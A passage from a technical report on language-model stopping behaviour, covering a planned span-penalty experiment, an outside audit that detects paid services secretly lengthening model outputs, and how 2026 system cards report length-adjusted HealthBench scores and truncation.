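| Falls with false spans but not random ones, EOS left out | Supports the claim that penalising false statements pushes models into low-knowledge regions, if answers also run past these points and the added sentences are less accurate |
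| Falls equally with false and random spans, EOS left out | Any penalty of this size delays stopping, whether or not the span is false |
| Falls only when EOS is in the penalty | The penalty on EOS is responsible |
| Stays the same, but answers get longer | The penalty changed the text, for example by making sentences longer, but not the choice to stop at a given point |
| Rises | Counts against the claim for this model and method |

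If the biography is longer but its added sentences are as accurate as the rest, that would also count against the claim, even if the stopping probability had fallen.

The stopping probability at a fixed prefix has almost no sampling noise, while answer length has a lot. If the probability is 0.20 at every sentence end, answers average 5 sentences, with a standard deviation of about 4.5. But training results vary with the random seed, so each version needs several training runs with different seeds.

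Fixed answers keep the training text identical, but most reinforcement learning uses the model's own rollouts, which change as it learns. A second round of the test should therefore use rollouts, and the developer should record which ones the penalty affects. *ScienceIDE* (2026), which trains agents on scientific software, reports such a check on a penalty that its researchers later switched off. In one run, the penalty applied to 142 samples (28%), of which 119 had already failed. With that much overlap, it would be hard to tell the effect of a span penalty from that of a low reward.

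The experiments described so far contain parts of this design, but none combines them all. The interpretations in the table are therefore predictions about what the test could show.

### Auditing a paid service from outside

Most customers of a paid service can't run these tests, because they see only the text and the number of tokens billed. But a provider that charges by the token earns more from longer answers, and could secretly interfere with stopping to lengthen them. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed an audit for this problem in *The More It Says, the More You Pay*.

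Researchers first tested five hidden ways of lengthening a model's output on four open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Each made the average output more than ten times as long on every model, but accuracy fell by only 1.9 percentage points on average. Customers therefore can't rely on wrong answers to reveal the lengthening. They can't rely on length alone either, because they don't know how long the normal answer would have been.

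The audit relies on the effect levelling off. Once hidden lengthening was in place, strengthening it or adding another kind usually had much less effect. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the probability of stopping, which fell sharply at first and then only slightly. The token limit doesn't explain the pattern, since only 1.3% of the lengthened answers reached it.

The measurement of stopping probability is weaker evidence than it seems, because it is averaged over every position in an answer. Longer answers have more positions where EOS is very unlikely, which lowers the average even if the model is just as likely to stop at the end. If EOS has a probability of 0.90 at the end and zero everywhere else, the average is about 0.03 for an answer of 30 tokens, 0.003 for 300 and 0.0015 for 600. These averages also fall sharply and then level off. Measuring EOS probability on the same prefixes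 with and without the lengthening would show whether the model became less likely to stop. The audit uses only answer lengths, so it could work even if this explanation is wrong.

The auditor sends each of 20 questions twice, in separate requests, and adds an instruction to write a longer answer to one of them. This instruction should make the answer much longer in a normal service, but only slightly longer if the provider has already lengthened the answer. A question scores 2 points if the instruction doesn't lengthen the answer, 1 point if it lengthens it by up to 60%, and 0 otherwise. The auditor flags the service if its three highest scores total at least 3, so one answer that doesn't grow and another that grows by only 20% are enough, whatever happens on the other 18. This helps to catch providers that lengthen only some of their answers.

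With 20 questions, the audit's average detection score was 85.1%. This score is the chance of a flag averaged over every possible share of lengthened requests, from none to all, so it isn't the percentage of dishonest providers caught. A rival method that needs a trusted copy of the model scored 71.7%. With 50 questions, the new audit scored 94.4%.

False positives averaged 0.02% with no system prompt (standing instructions a provider can give a model), 1.83% with a generic prompt to be helpful, and 0.73% with a safety prompt. The rate for Qwen3-32B with the helpfulness prompt was higher, at 7.30%.

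Chen and colleagues then audited 15 third-party services that offered models from OpenAI's GPT family, and flagged 7. They kept the services anonymous and stressed that a flag is not proof of intent, because they couldn't see how any of the services worked.

The results also differ by model. The audit flagged none of the four services offering GPT-4o mini, but seven of the ten offering versions of GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.6. Six of those seven scored exactly 3, the minimum for a flag. Newer models may respond less to a request for more text, and the false-positive tests included no GPT models. However, services offering the same model sometimes got different results, as with GPT-5.4 mini, where the audit flagged four of five. Sending the same questions through OpenAI's own service would help separate the effect of the model from that of the provider.

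The audit does not test for training penalties. If a developer's training had made a model very wordy, adding a request for length might have little effect, and the audit could not distinguish this from interference by the provider. The audit would probably miss a smaller change, because a model whose answers had grown from five sentences to seven could still write much more when asked. It also doesn't check whether the extra text is true.

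### What developers publish

Developers can measure stopping directly, but the length figures in their 2026 system cards, the reports they release with new models, are mostly averages. Some of the most detailed figures come from HealthBench, which grades answers to health questions against lists of criteria, and from HealthBench Professional, a version for clinicians. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that a longer answer has more chances to meet the criteria, so developers could raise scores by making answers longer but no more useful.

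OpenAI therefore adjusts the scores for length. For every 500 characters beyond 2,000, an answer loses 2.99 points on HealthBench and 1.47 on HealthBench Professional, and answers under 2,000 characters gain points at the same rates. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also gives raw and adjusted scores. The lengths for Opus 5 in the table are estimates from the gap between its raw and adjusted scores, assuming Anthropic used the same rates.

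| Model | HealthBench, raw → adjusted | Average characters | HealthBench Professional, raw → adjusted | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 → 56.5 | 2,313 | 57.2 → 51.8 | 3,818 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.6 → 57.0 | 1,764 | 64.1 → 60.5 | 3,228 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.9 → 58.3 | 1,760 | 68.2 → 64.7 | 3,185 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67.1 → 57.8 | about 3,600 | 73.4 → 59.8 | about 6,600 |

On HealthBench, GPT-5.5 has a higher raw score than GPT-6 Astra but a lower length-adjusted score. The adjustment lowers Opus 5's score by 9.3 points on HealthBench and 13.6 on HealthBench Professional, which suggests that its answers were about twice as long as Astra's. Anthropic used its own model as the grader, so scores from the two companies are not strictly comparable. The adjustment makes scores fairer, but it takes off as much for a necessary warning as for a repeated sentence of the same length,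 so it doesn't show whether answers ended in the right place.

Anthropic reports that Opus 5's responses tend to be too long and detailed in some conversations about reducing harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 declines to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5, and gives both more correct and more incorrect answers. Declining to answer resembles stopping before a doubtful claim, but this result doesn't show how the model behaves partway through a long answer.

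OpenAI tests factual accuracy on conversations where users reported errors. It measures whether a new response contains any error and whether it repeats the reported one. Astra makes substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol. But a response with fewer claims has fewer chances to contain an error, so readers also need the number of claims to judge how much of the improvement comes from saying less.

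There is much less information about truncation. The contents lists of both Anthropic cards have sections on factual hallucinations but none on truncation, stopping or runaway output. According to a footnote in the Opus 5 card, 10 of 1,260 attempts at a set of organic chemistry tasks timed out. Anthropic left them out of the score and estimates that this changed it by at most 0.006. A time limit is different from a token limit, but in both cases the developer has to decide whether an unfinished attempt counts as wrong.

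OpenAI's developer documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a maximum output of 128,000 tokens, which doesn't show how often answers reach that limit. OpenAI reports elsewhere that Astra achieved stronger results in several evaluations with substantially fewer output tokens. The company's launch post says it trained Astra to include only the context that matters. Neither statement gives a truncation rate or compares stopping before and after training.

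Developers could easily publish a basic truncation rate. Anthropic's service, for example, already labels each response that reaches its token limit, so the company could count these labels for each benchmark and report the limit next to the result. Measuring stopping probabilities would require a separate test at fixed prefixes. If a model's weights are private, only the developer or an auditor with access to the model could run this test.
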